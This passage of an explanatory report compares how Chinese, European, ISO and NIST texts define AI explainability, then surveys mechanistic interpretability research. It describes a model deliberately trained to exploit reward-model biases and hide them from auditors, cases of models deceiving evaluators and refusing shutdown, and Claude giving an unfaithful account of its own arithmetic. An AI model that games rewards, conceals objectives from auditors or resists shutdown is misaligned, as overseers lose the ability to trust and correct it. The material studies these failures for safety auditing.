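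Competition and frequent model releases would also hinder an explainability requirement. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. After discussing a restriction on copyrighted works, a note by CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often. A duty to explain a model's internals would probably be even harder to enforce, because every retrained model would need a new explanation and a company that skipped the work could release its model sooner.

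In the foreword to its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, describes AI as harder to test and evaluate than traditional network and data security, with defences still at an exploratory stage. CAICT proposes an industry-wide framework of action that builds on its earlier work, including a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI. If specialists are still working out how to test AI for safety in general, a test for faithful explanations is unlikely to be ready soon.

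More specific requirements may appear first in banking. In January 2026, TC260 circulated a draft practice guide on the safe application of AI, whose drafters included two of China's largest banks, ICBC and the Agricultural Bank of China. In June, the national financial regulator issued guidance on developing and using AI safely in banking and insurance (listed in the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊*). Banks also have a practical reason to care about explainability because they must give customers and supervisors reasons for refusing credit.

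The article on digital finance by 张 and colleagues, discussed earlier, reports a consistency score for SHAP and LIME, which was usually 0.5 to 0.65. The framework includes no such number, but a regulator could set a minimum score. If the minimum were 0.8, most of the results in that study would fail.

Such a threshold would be easy to apply but would not measure what TC260 asked for, because two tools can agree even if neither reflects "the process by which AI systems produce outcomes". A bank could also raise its score by choosing two tools that work similarly.

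### Agents in version 3.0

Version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026, keeps the earlier sequence of classifying risks, proposing technical responses and adding wider governance measures. Xinhua's short announcement says TC260 has updated all three parts but does not mention explainability. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, describes the contents in more detail. It calls the separate treatment of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and of AI in robots and other physical machines the biggest structural change.

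An appendix on agents recommends giving each one its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs. It also says that a human should approve high-risk actions, and that a company retiring an agent should withdraw its credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews likens this to the way an organisation hires, authorises and dismisses staff. The approach needs little explainability because a company can restrict an agent's access without understanding why it acts as it does, just as an employer can restrict a clerk's access without knowing the clerk's motives.

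But version 3.0 also analyses real cases of models that deceived evaluators and refused orders to shut down, according to OhmyNews. These cases cast doubt on two defences the earlier versions relied on, testing and emergency controls. If a model behaves well only when tested, good test results prove little. Evaluators then need other evidence, and the model's internal computation is an obvious place to look for it. Version 1.0 put explainability and loss of control in different parts of its list, and cases like these give TC260 a practical reason to bring them together.

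### Guidance at home and diplomacy abroad

The weight to give the framework's statements on explainability depends partly on TC260's intended audience. Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 mainly addresses Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. The first version had already led to domestic standards. The CAC also chose a domestic event, the annual cybersecurity week, for the release of version 2.0, although the United Nations General Assembly met the following week and China announced a different AI initiative there. Sheehan and Singer see the framework's international role as leading by example rather than preparing a particular agreement.

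There is also good evidence of that international role. TC260 published official English translations of the first two versions, and in version 1.0 it called for an international AI governance institution within the United Nations framework and for work through APEC, the G20 and BRICS. State media presented version 2.0 to foreign readers in similar terms, for instance in Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). An expert quoted in China Daily said version 2.0 aligned China further with international norms such as trustworthy AI. The day after version 3.0 was released, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it when journalists asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

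Some passages make most sense as diplomacy. OhmyNews singles out a clause in version 3.0 that counts supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. TC260 had already made much the same complaint about "certain countries" in version 1.0. The complaint has much more to do with American restrictions on chips than with how models work.

By contrast, the passages on explainability contain no complaint about other countries, and they describe a problem engineers would recognise. They are more likely to reflect what Chinese specialists think about AI, which fits Sheehan and Singer's view of the whole document. The wording is vague enough that a diplomat can endorse a clear explanation of a system's "reasoning logic" without deciding what would count as one, but TC260 will have to decide that if it turns the sentence into a standard.

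## How standards bodies define explainability

If TC260 turns its sentence on explainability into a standard, it can draw on existing definitions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 1/SC 42. The national standards bodies of China, Germany, France and other European countries are members and vote on the same texts. A text can pass without unanimous support, so some members may disagree with definitions in a published standard.

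Standards can supply details that laws leave out. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, but it does not specify what an inspector should check. A standard can list the documents a provider must produce, the tests it must run and the results it must reach. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

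### Four documents and three words

The committee's basic vocabulary is ISO/IEC 22989, intended for both experts and people outside the field (ISO/IEC, 2022). It defines transparency as the property that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". Its definition of explainability, as reproduced by the technology industry association ITI (2022), is a system's ability to express the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that people can follow. An explanation should give the reason the system made a decision, without arguing that it was the best one.

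Two documents from 2025 build on this vocabulary. One of them, ISO/IEC 12792, which Europe has adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), deals with transparency. It sorts the information a company might disclose into four groups: the system's context, the system as a whole, the models inside it and the datasets. The items range from recommended uses to what the company paid the people who labelled its data. The group on models concerns "the internal functioning of the system", but its headings include the type of technology, the procedure for building the model, the hardware and the computing cost, all of which a company could report without the understanding of a network that mechanistic interpretability seeks.

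The other document is TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability that ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025. ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing or ISO's members are not ready to agree on a full international standard. In the introduction, ISO/IEC complains of "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term to help companies comply with legal requirements whichever word a regulator has used. Under TS 6254, a system is explainable if it "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

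The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the result means to the user. In the shopkeeper's case, the model gave her 540 points (what) by deducting points for her debts and her young business (how), and the score means that the bank considers her too likely to default (why).

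| Document | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Appropriate information reaches the relevant people | The system expresses the important factors behind its results | Apparently no separate definition |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | The same idea, with a long list of items to disclose | Relies on the terms in 22989 | Relies on the terms in 22989 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | As in 22989 | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | Mostly part of explainability |
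| NIST framework | What happened | How the system reached the decision | Why, and what the output means to the user |

In ISO/IEC 22989, an explanation answers the question "why", whereas NIST assigns that question to interpretability. ITI uses both schemes on the same page, first giving the ISO definition and then suggesting that explainability is more about how a decision is made and interpretability more about its cause.

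NIST's usage also conflicts with that of AI safety researchers. NIST describes explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, so under its definition mechanistic interpretability would be called "mechanistic explainability". But NIST also combines the two terms, listing "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI in a list quoted in CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025). ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, uses another term, "explicability", in the title of a March 2025 specification.

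### A scorecard that explains nothing

The difference between the two ISO definitions matters for very simple models. A scorecard that anyone can read does not express anything by itself, so it arguably fails the ISO/IEC 22989 definition until somebody adds a tool that reports the important factors. It meets the TS 6254 definition because a loan officer can see the reasons in it. A note to TS 6254 clarifies that methods of explainability include those that let people form their own interpretations.

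Researchers also disagree about whether interpretability and explainability differ. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) treats a simple linear model as interpretable as it stands, but explainable only when some technique communicates its weights. The paper also notes that other researchers use the words as synonyms, and that "transparency" means the same as interpretability if one considers only the algorithm.

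TS 6254 keeps one narrower sense of interpretability. The final draft of March 2025 defines "intrinsic interpretability" as the property of a model whose criteria and decision process are intelligible from its structure or content (ISO/IEC, 2025). According to a note, a structure with millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. The draft also splits "black box" into two terms. A "closed box" is a system from which people can obtain only the outputs, and an "opaque box" is one that lacks intrinsic interpretability. These terms match the earlier distinction between secrecy and complexity, so a neural network with published weights is an opaque box but not a closed one.

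### Reasons that need not be the model's own

TS 6254 defines explainability in terms of "reasons", and its final draft allows two kinds. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification gives information that would be enough to choose the decision, "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process". The draft defines an explanation as an understandable expression of either.

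Suppose the bank's network rejected the shopkeeper's loan application because of her postcode. The bank could still write to her that debts equal to half her income and only two years in business are sufficient grounds for refusing a loan. If that is true under its lending policy, the letter contains a justification and so counts as an explanation under the draft. The letter would not satisfy the Court of Justice, which required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in CK's case.

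There are good reasons to include justifications. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system may mainly want to know whether the symptoms support it, and a sound medical argument helps her even if the network reached the diagnosis in a different way. Justifications become a problem when a company gives one to someone who needs a rationale. One aim listed in the draft is to make sure that a decision "was taken for the right reasons", which a justification cannot show.

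ISO/IEC 22989 is stricter than TS 6254 in this respect, though perhaps unintentionally. Its definition refers to factors "influencing" the results, so a system that names factors with no influence does not meet it. But the definition provides no way to check whether the factors had any influence.

### Evidence that an explanation is faithful

The UK's AI Standards Hub held a workshop on early drafts of ISO/IEC 12792 and TS 6254, apparently in January 2023. According to the published results, *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, participants from outside the committee proposed defining transparency as the availability of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information". They debated whether "truthful" would be better than "faithful".

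The workshop's proposals included two definitions of explainability, one for algorithms and one for policy. The algorithmic definition required a system to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior". The policy definition required only concise and useful information beyond the system's results, which could include documentation or basic training in algorithms for non-specialists. The organisers planned to send the proposals to the committee's working group. The published definition contains neither "faithful" nor "correctly", and it does not separate policy from algorithms. ISO/IEC 12792 calls for "appropriate" or "relevant" information.

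The final draft of TS 6254 does define something a company could measure, "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. For example, the simple two-fact model from the section on the GDPR refused the shopkeeper, whose debts were 50 per cent of her income and whose shop was two years old. If the bank explains that it refuses people with debts above 40 per cent, the explanation is wrong about a six-year-old shop with the same debts, which scores 590 and passes. A better explanation is that the bank refuses businesses less than three years old with debts above 40 per cent. This is still wrong about a three-year-old shop with debts of 60 per cent, which scores 555 and fails. The bank could test both explanations on 1,000 past applications and report how often each one predicts the decision.

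This would be an improvement on a letter that nobody tests, but behavioural accuracy compares explanations with decisions, not with the computation behind them. If most people with high debts in the bank's records also live in a few postcodes, an explanation based on debt could score well even if the network uses postcodes. An auditor could detect the mismatch by changing the postcode and keeping the debts the same.

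None of the four documents appears to require evidence of faithfulness. TS 6254 has a subclause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, and an annex on concerns such as over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. But its stated scope is to describe methods and help people choose them, so a company could follow it without setting a minimum for behavioural accuracy. NIST's framework is voluntary, and the two ISO/IEC standards on vocabulary and transparency do not set a threshold that explanations must meet either.

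### Where mechanistic methods would fit

The definitions in TS 6254 are broad enough to cover mechanistic interpretability. In the final draft, a "cause" of a decision can be the presence or absence of a step in the system's decision process, and a researcher who finds a circuit has arguably found such a step.

ISO/IEC divides its published list of methods into empirical analysis, post-hoc methods, inherently interpretable components, and methods that depend on the system's architecture or task. No heading mentions mechanistic interpretability, circuits or the features that researchers look for in a network's activations. The draft does define "feature", but as a measurable property of an object or event, such as the age of a shop. Interpretability researchers and standards engineers could therefore use the word in different senses without noticing at first.

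The closest heading to mechanistic interpretability is "ablation", which means removing or disabling part of a system and measuring what changes. Mechanistic researchers do this to components inside a network. ISO/IEC puts ablation under empirical analysis, next to error analysis and special test datasets. This suggests that its purpose there is to show how much a part contributes to performance, which is a weaker result than showing what the part computes. The text under the broader headings may still discuss research on internals, but the specification has no separate category for it.

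This may not matter much for now, because no company could meet a standard that required a complete account of a large model. The list is non-exhaustive, so a company could use mechanistic evidence without departing from the specification. But the specification contains little that would help an inspector judge whether that evidence was good.

### China's own vocabulary

China's national AI terminology standard, GB/T 41867, appeared in 2022, the same year as ISO/IEC 22989. Unlike the European edition of the ISO vocabulary, it is a separate text. The "GB/T" prefix marks it as a recommended standard, which companies do not have to follow. It seems to adapt the ISO definition of explainability closely, describing *kejieshixing* (explainability) as a system's ability to express the important factors affecting its results in a way people can understand. This comparison is tentative and would need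 checking against the Chinese wording before use in a joint text.

If it is right, the Chinese and ISO definitions both lean towards a list of influential factors, like the one SHAP produces. They allow an account of internal computation but do not require one. A Chinese bank and a European bank could both meet them by naming debt and the age of the business as factors.

Translation is harder with TS 6254 and NIST's framework. The draft's tracked changes show that the committee added "interpretability" to the title of TS 6254, which had previously mentioned only explainability. Since *kejieshixing* covers both words, a Chinese translator has to find a second term or drop the added word. Losing the distinction would matter little in TS 6254, which treats explainability as the umbrella term, but it would be serious in NIST's framework, because the same Chinese word would cover both "how" and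 "why".

### European harmonised standards in late 2026

Europe has taken much of its vocabulary directly from ISO. CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards organisations, adopted *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023), which is identical to the international text. In 2025 they also adopted ISO/IEC 12792 without modification, after their AI committee had worked on it with SC 42. National standards bodies in 34 countries had to adopt ISO/IEC 12792 by May 2026 and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

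However, a European standard is not automatically a harmonised one. The catalogue entry for EN ISO/IEC 12792 records its adoption but no citation in the Official Journal, so following it does not in itself create a presumption that a provider complies with Article 13. The standard would also be a poor substitute for Article 13, because it lets an organisation leave out items that do not suit its case and weigh the costs of disclosure against the benefits. Article 13 lists information that the instructions for use must contain, including known risks, which a provider cannot leave out even if they are expensive to describe.

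In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Act, on topics including transparency and human oversight. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a draft in late 2025. At that time, CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, but it is uncertain whether they are on schedule. A supplier should check the Official Journal before telling a bank that its product benefits from the presumption of conformity.

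The European committee uses ISO's vocabulary in these standards but is writing most of the requirements itself, because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas many ISO standards cover how an organisation manages its own affairs. The same engineers may therefore define explainability with their Chinese colleagues in one committee and set the related requirements for European companies in another.

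One general standard may not be specific enough for explanations either. CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, argues that any additional interpretability requirements should come from guidelines or standards for specific risk areas, because such requirements involve trade-offs with other objectives, including accuracy. A standard for credit scoring could require an explanation to predict the effect of paying off a debt, which would make no sense for software that reads X-rays. CERRE also wants these rules to stay consistent with the Act's general framework, and a shared vocabulary would help.

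### One definition, three kinds of evidence

CEN-CENELEC's edition of ISO/IEC 12792 says that a standard taxonomy helps people "better understand each other by using the same terminology". The definition of explainability in TS 6254 is a good test of this claim because it refers to a "given human audience" without specifying which one. If a company sells the same credit model in Frankfurt and Shanghai, each office could choose a different audience when showing that people can comprehend the reasons for the model's behaviour.

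The Frankfurt office chooses refused customers as its audience. It sends them letters saying what change would have got them the loan, then asks 50 of them what they would need to change. If 45 answer correctly, it has decent evidence that they understood. The Shanghai office chooses to write for inspectors. It prepares a file on the data, the main factors and how the service uses the score, and records that the inspectors could follow it and had no further questions. A safety team at the company's headquarters chooses its own engineers as the audience. It changes values inside the network and checks whether the score moves as its account of the computation predicts.

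All three could claim to meet the definition, but none could use another's evidence. The official, the judge and the researcher in the original loan example likewise needed different explanations. The audience matters more here than the country. In Tang's case, a Chinese court did not accept information from a filing as an explanation of a particular decision, and in Europe the AI Office receives documentation that no customer will see.

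The shared vocabulary still lets the offices state the difference. The final draft of TS 6254 calls an explanation "local" if it covers a single prediction, like the Frankfurt letters, and "global" if it covers how the model generally makes predictions, like much of the Shanghai file. Either office could also say whether its explanation is a rationale or a justification, and how high the explanation's behavioural accuracy is. A Chinese and a European regulator could accept the definition without changing what they do now. If they also had to agree on the audience, the kind of reason and the minimum accuracy, at least one of them would probably have to ask companies for new evidence.

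## Mechanistic interpretability: reading a model's internal computation

The safety team is practising mechanistic interpretability when it changes values inside the bank's network and checks whether the score changes as predicted. Researchers in this field want to know what a model computes to produce an output, including any computation that its output doesn't describe. Like regulators, they want explanations that people can understand, but they will reject an explanation if an experiment on the network contradicts it.

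Safety motivates much of this work. A model might deceive its testers, pursue an objective nobody intended, or recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. In each case, its answers could look exactly like those of a harmless model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that safety measures based on a model's behaviour are not robust to such failures. If a deceptive answer comes from a different computation than an honest one, researchers who can read the computation have a chance of telling the two answers apart.

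### More concepts than units

Reading a network by finding out what each unit responds to is the obvious method, but it often fails because some units respond to unrelated things, as the unit mentioned earlier does to legal text, DNA and Hebrew. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units and so cannot have a separate unit for each one.

A layer with only two units can still represent three concepts if each concept has its own pattern across both units:

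| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 1 | 0 |
| DNA | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Hebrew | −0.5 | −0.87 |

These patterns are directions 120 degrees apart. We can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each unit's activation by the concept's number for that unit and adding the two products. A passage about DNA produces the activations −0.5 and 0.87, which give about 1 for DNA and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. If negative results count as zero, only DNA remains, which is correct. Unit 1 alone could not distinguish DNA from Hebrew, because it has the same value for both.

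For a legal text about a DNA patent, the model would add the first two patterns. The readings would be 0.5 for legal text, 0.5 for DNA and −1 for Hebrew, which are weaker but still show which concepts are present. If all three concepts were present, the patterns would cancel out and every reading would be zero. Superposition therefore works only when few of the possible concepts are present at once, and tools for undoing it rely on the same condition.

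### Sparse autoencoders

In the two-unit example the directions are known. In a real model, researchers have to find them, and the most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. Let x be the list of activations in one layer. The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The matrix W turns x into a much longer list f, which holds the strength of each feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrix D then uses the features to build x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations, and each column of D is one feature's direction. In the standard version, training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this quantity as small as possible:

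‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild x from thousands of features at once, and the result would be as hard to interpret as the original activations.

A newer version replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, keeps only the k strongest features for each activation. In one of the Qwen models, each layer's activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder can use 50 or 100 of its 65,536 features at a time to describe it. The team also added a term to the training objective to reduce the number of features that never become active.

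The features have no names at first. Researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. The label they choose is a guess, which they can test by changing the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activation, d is the feature's direction and α is the size of the change. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The Qwen team tried this on a reply that had switched from English to Chinese. The reply strongly activated a feature the team had associated with Chinese text, and when they suppressed it, the model answered in English. Strengthening a different feature made the model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style.

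These experiments show that the features influence the output, which a list of matching passages cannot show. The labels may still be incomplete, because a feature labelled "Chinese" might also affect something that nobody measured.

### From features to steps

An autoencoder can list the active features in a layer, but not how they lead to the next layer's features or to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced a way to trace these connections in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model takes on one particular prompt. Unlike a Shapley attribution, it includes quantities inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the American company Anthropic. They worked roughly as follows:

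1. They trained a replacement for the parts of the model that process information at each word. It imitated those parts with 30 million features, few of which were active at any time.
2. They ran a prompt and copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. They added error terms wherever the replacement's activations differed from the original's.
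3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The features became points in a graph and the contributions became arrows.
4. They removed points and arrows that made little difference, then grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppressed or swapped groups of features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

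The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as Claude in a different way. The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude until the researchers test it by intervening in Claude itself.

One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude correctly answered Austin, but it might have memorised a link between the two cities. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

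The same method worked on a medical question. Researchers described to Claude a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked which further symptom to check. Features for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt did not contain the word. Claude suggested visual disturbances, but when researchers suppressed those features, it suggested a symptom of gallbladder or bile duct disease instead. This comes fairly close to what the European Court asked for in CK's case, an account of the principles a system actually applied to one person, though a patient would still need someone to explain it in plain language.

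### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95, and the attribution graph showed two main pathways running at the same time.

One pathway estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other pathway found the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 worked like an entry in a memorised addition table, and led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

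The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method, which children learn at school. The researchers traced the answer again inside this longer conversation and found the same features.

Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to do sums through adjustments to its weights that produced correct answers. Training did not require these separate skills to match, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Claude meant to mislead anyone.

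The researchers found further evidence that the last-digit feature is labelled correctly. It was active in a list of academic citations, where the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The model in effect added the volume number to a year ending in 9 and predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, which should give a last digit of 8, the prediction changed to 1998.

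Claude's account of its addition would pass several of the tests in the laws and standards discussed so far. It is concise and easy to follow. Under the final draft of TS 6254, it would count as a justification, because carrying the 1 is a sound way to reach 95. It would have perfect behavioural accuracy on the sums Claude gets right, because the school method gives the same answers. It also supports correct counterfactuals, for example that Claude would have answered 96 if asked for 36 + 60.

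However, the explanation does not meet the European Court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied", or TC260's request for an account that accurately reflects how a system produces its results. Nobody could tell this from correct answers alone. An unfaithful explanation is harmless when the model is adding numbers, but it may harm someone who has been refused a loan.

### An audit for a hidden objective

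In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams of people investigated a model whose developers had deliberately given it such an objective, and that methods from this exercise later informed audits of production models.

The objective exploited a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will like, then train the main model to earn high scores from it. If the reward model has a bias, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, the main model can score well by adding chocolate to every recipe. The audited model had learned to exploit many such biases and to hide that it was doing so.

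Using questions alone, Marks and colleagues found information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation instead of its own. They found it in 11.4 per cent when the model completed a text that described an assistant in the third person.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, rewarded it for exploiting those biases, and then trained it not to confess. An automated interrogator questioned it in 100 conversations for each setting. The confession rate fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator was given the secret. The two sampling techniques that had worked on the original model also failed.

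The researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on the ordinary version of Llama. They added up each feature's activity over many prompts and looked at the 20 most active. One of these was active where the model exploited a bias, for example when it quoted a country's population for no reason or recommended a film. It was also active on the invented documents that described the biases. The model seems to have connected these very different habits internally, though its answers did not disclose them.

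This evidence is promising but has a few weaknesses. The researchers already knew the objective, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team to it. In ordinary Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific content, such as chemistry terms, so an auditor might have dismissed it. The developers also planted the objective deliberately, and one that arose by accident might leave fainter traces.

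The experiment still shows why the type of access matters. An evaluator with only an API could have repeated the failed questioning but could not have searched the model's features. Article 92 of the AI Act leaves open whether the Commission's evaluators could search them.

### Concepts that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is used to find concepts that a model is disposed to put into words, even if it doesn't. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which here measure how each activation affects each output.

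The J-lens averages these effects over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). An activation might make the word "Texas" more likely for reasons peculiar to one sentence, so an effect that persists on average is better evidence that the activation represents Texas. The researchers call the set of representations they found this way the J-space.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a language model's internal computation with a theory of the human brain. In this theory, a small part of what the brain processes enters a "global workspace", where a person can report it and reason with it, while most processing stays automatic. In the paper's example, people can describe a plan to go shopping but not the adjustments that keep them upright.

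In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the J-space from the standpoint of global workspace theory and locate it in a band of the model's middle layers. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the Anthropic researchers, and the paper changed partly in response, so their commentary is closer to peer review than to an independent replication. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

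An auditor can use the J-lens without settling that question. If a model is ready to output that it is being tested but writes something else, the lens might reveal this. But the lens finds things that the model could report. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not report the two pathways it used for addition, and a harmful computation of that automatic kind might not appear in the J-space.

### What the methods miss

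Lindsey and colleagues found that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms and that their published examples are a biased sample. If the same share held for loan applications, a bank could give about 25 of every 100 refused customers a partial explanation of the model's internal computation.

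The graphs also leave out much of the role of attention. They treat the attention patterns as given, so they cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. For one French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the graph left out a crucial step that worked by changing where the model directed its attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) points out the related problem that dozens of attention components can influence a single arrow in a graph.

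Showing that a mechanism is absent is particularly hard. In about half of the rhyming couplets that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote, researchers found features for the rhyming word before the model had begun the line, which suggests that it planned ahead. In the rest, Claude may have improvised, or the replacement model may have lacked features for the planned words.

The same ambiguity is much more serious for safety. Barez and colleagues argue that a model has not passed a test just because researchers find no "deception circuits" in its replacement. The original model may contain a mechanism that the replacement does not reproduce. A regulator could therefore treat a harmful mechanism, once confirmed by intervention, as evidence against a model, but a failed search would not prove the model safe.

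Some new designs add to the difficulty. Many recent models divide some layers into separate "experts" (from 8 to more than 256) and use only a few for each input. If a researcher changes an activation, later layers may switch to different experts, which makes it hard to tell what the change itself did. Other designs may be more accessible. *DLM-Scope*, by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, applied sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, which refine a text in several passes rather than writing it word by word.

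The work is also slow because people have to label the features in each graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes having language models do this. Automatic labels would make larger studies possible, though somebody would have to check the labelling model too. The paper also acknowledges that progress in interpretability can help make AI more capable.

### When a simpler tool works better

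The most influential criticism of sparse autoencoders came from researchers who used them, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In 2025, they compared autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to give a single score, such as the likelihood that a request is harmful. Researchers set the weights using examples that people have labelled.

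The autoencoders did worse than the probes, which also took little compute. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods gave similar results to sparse autoencoders on several other tasks, including finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data.

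One reply is that probes and autoencoders do different jobs. To train a probe for harmful requests, somebody has to know in advance that harmful requests are the problem and collect examples. An autoencoder can reveal something nobody thought to look for, as the feature in the altered Llama model might have done. Kantamneni and colleagues say they cannot rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

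This reply is partly convincing, but it makes the case for autoencoders harder to test. Researchers can measure how often a detector of harmful prompts is wrong, but supporters of a tool for unexpected discoveries can always say that the important discovery is still to come. The fairest test would be further audits in which one team has an autoencoder, another has only simpler tools, and neither knows in advance what is hidden in the model.

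Partly because of such results, some researchers have adopted more modest goals. Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach, which judges methods by how much they help with particular safety tasks, from an ambitious one, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding. A pragmatic researcher would accept a probe that catches most attempts at deception, even if nobody can explain how the model deceives. An ambitious researcher would worry that the probe has learned to detect a side effect of deception in the training examples and will miss new kinds of deception.

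Barez and colleagues take neither side. They say the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested, and they recommend using interpretability as one safeguard among several. They also complain that researchers use incompatible measures of success, and propose judging every method on five points, including how faithful its account is and, separately, how well people can understand it. Claude's explanation of its sum would score well on understanding but badly on faithfulness. Until researchers agree on such measures, a standards body that wanted to require mechanistic evidence would have no accepted threshold to adopt.

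Companies are similarly cautious in their safety reports. A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which accompanies the full card, makes seven main points about the model, citing evidence from tests, simulated tasks, attempts to break the safeguards and monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning. The overview mentions no findings from the model's activations.

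### Written reasoning is a different kind of evidence

A model's chain of thought is part of its output, so reading it is a way of studying the model's behaviour, though people sometimes describe it as a view of the model's internal reasoning. It is unusually informative compared with other behaviour, but it can omit what changed the answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

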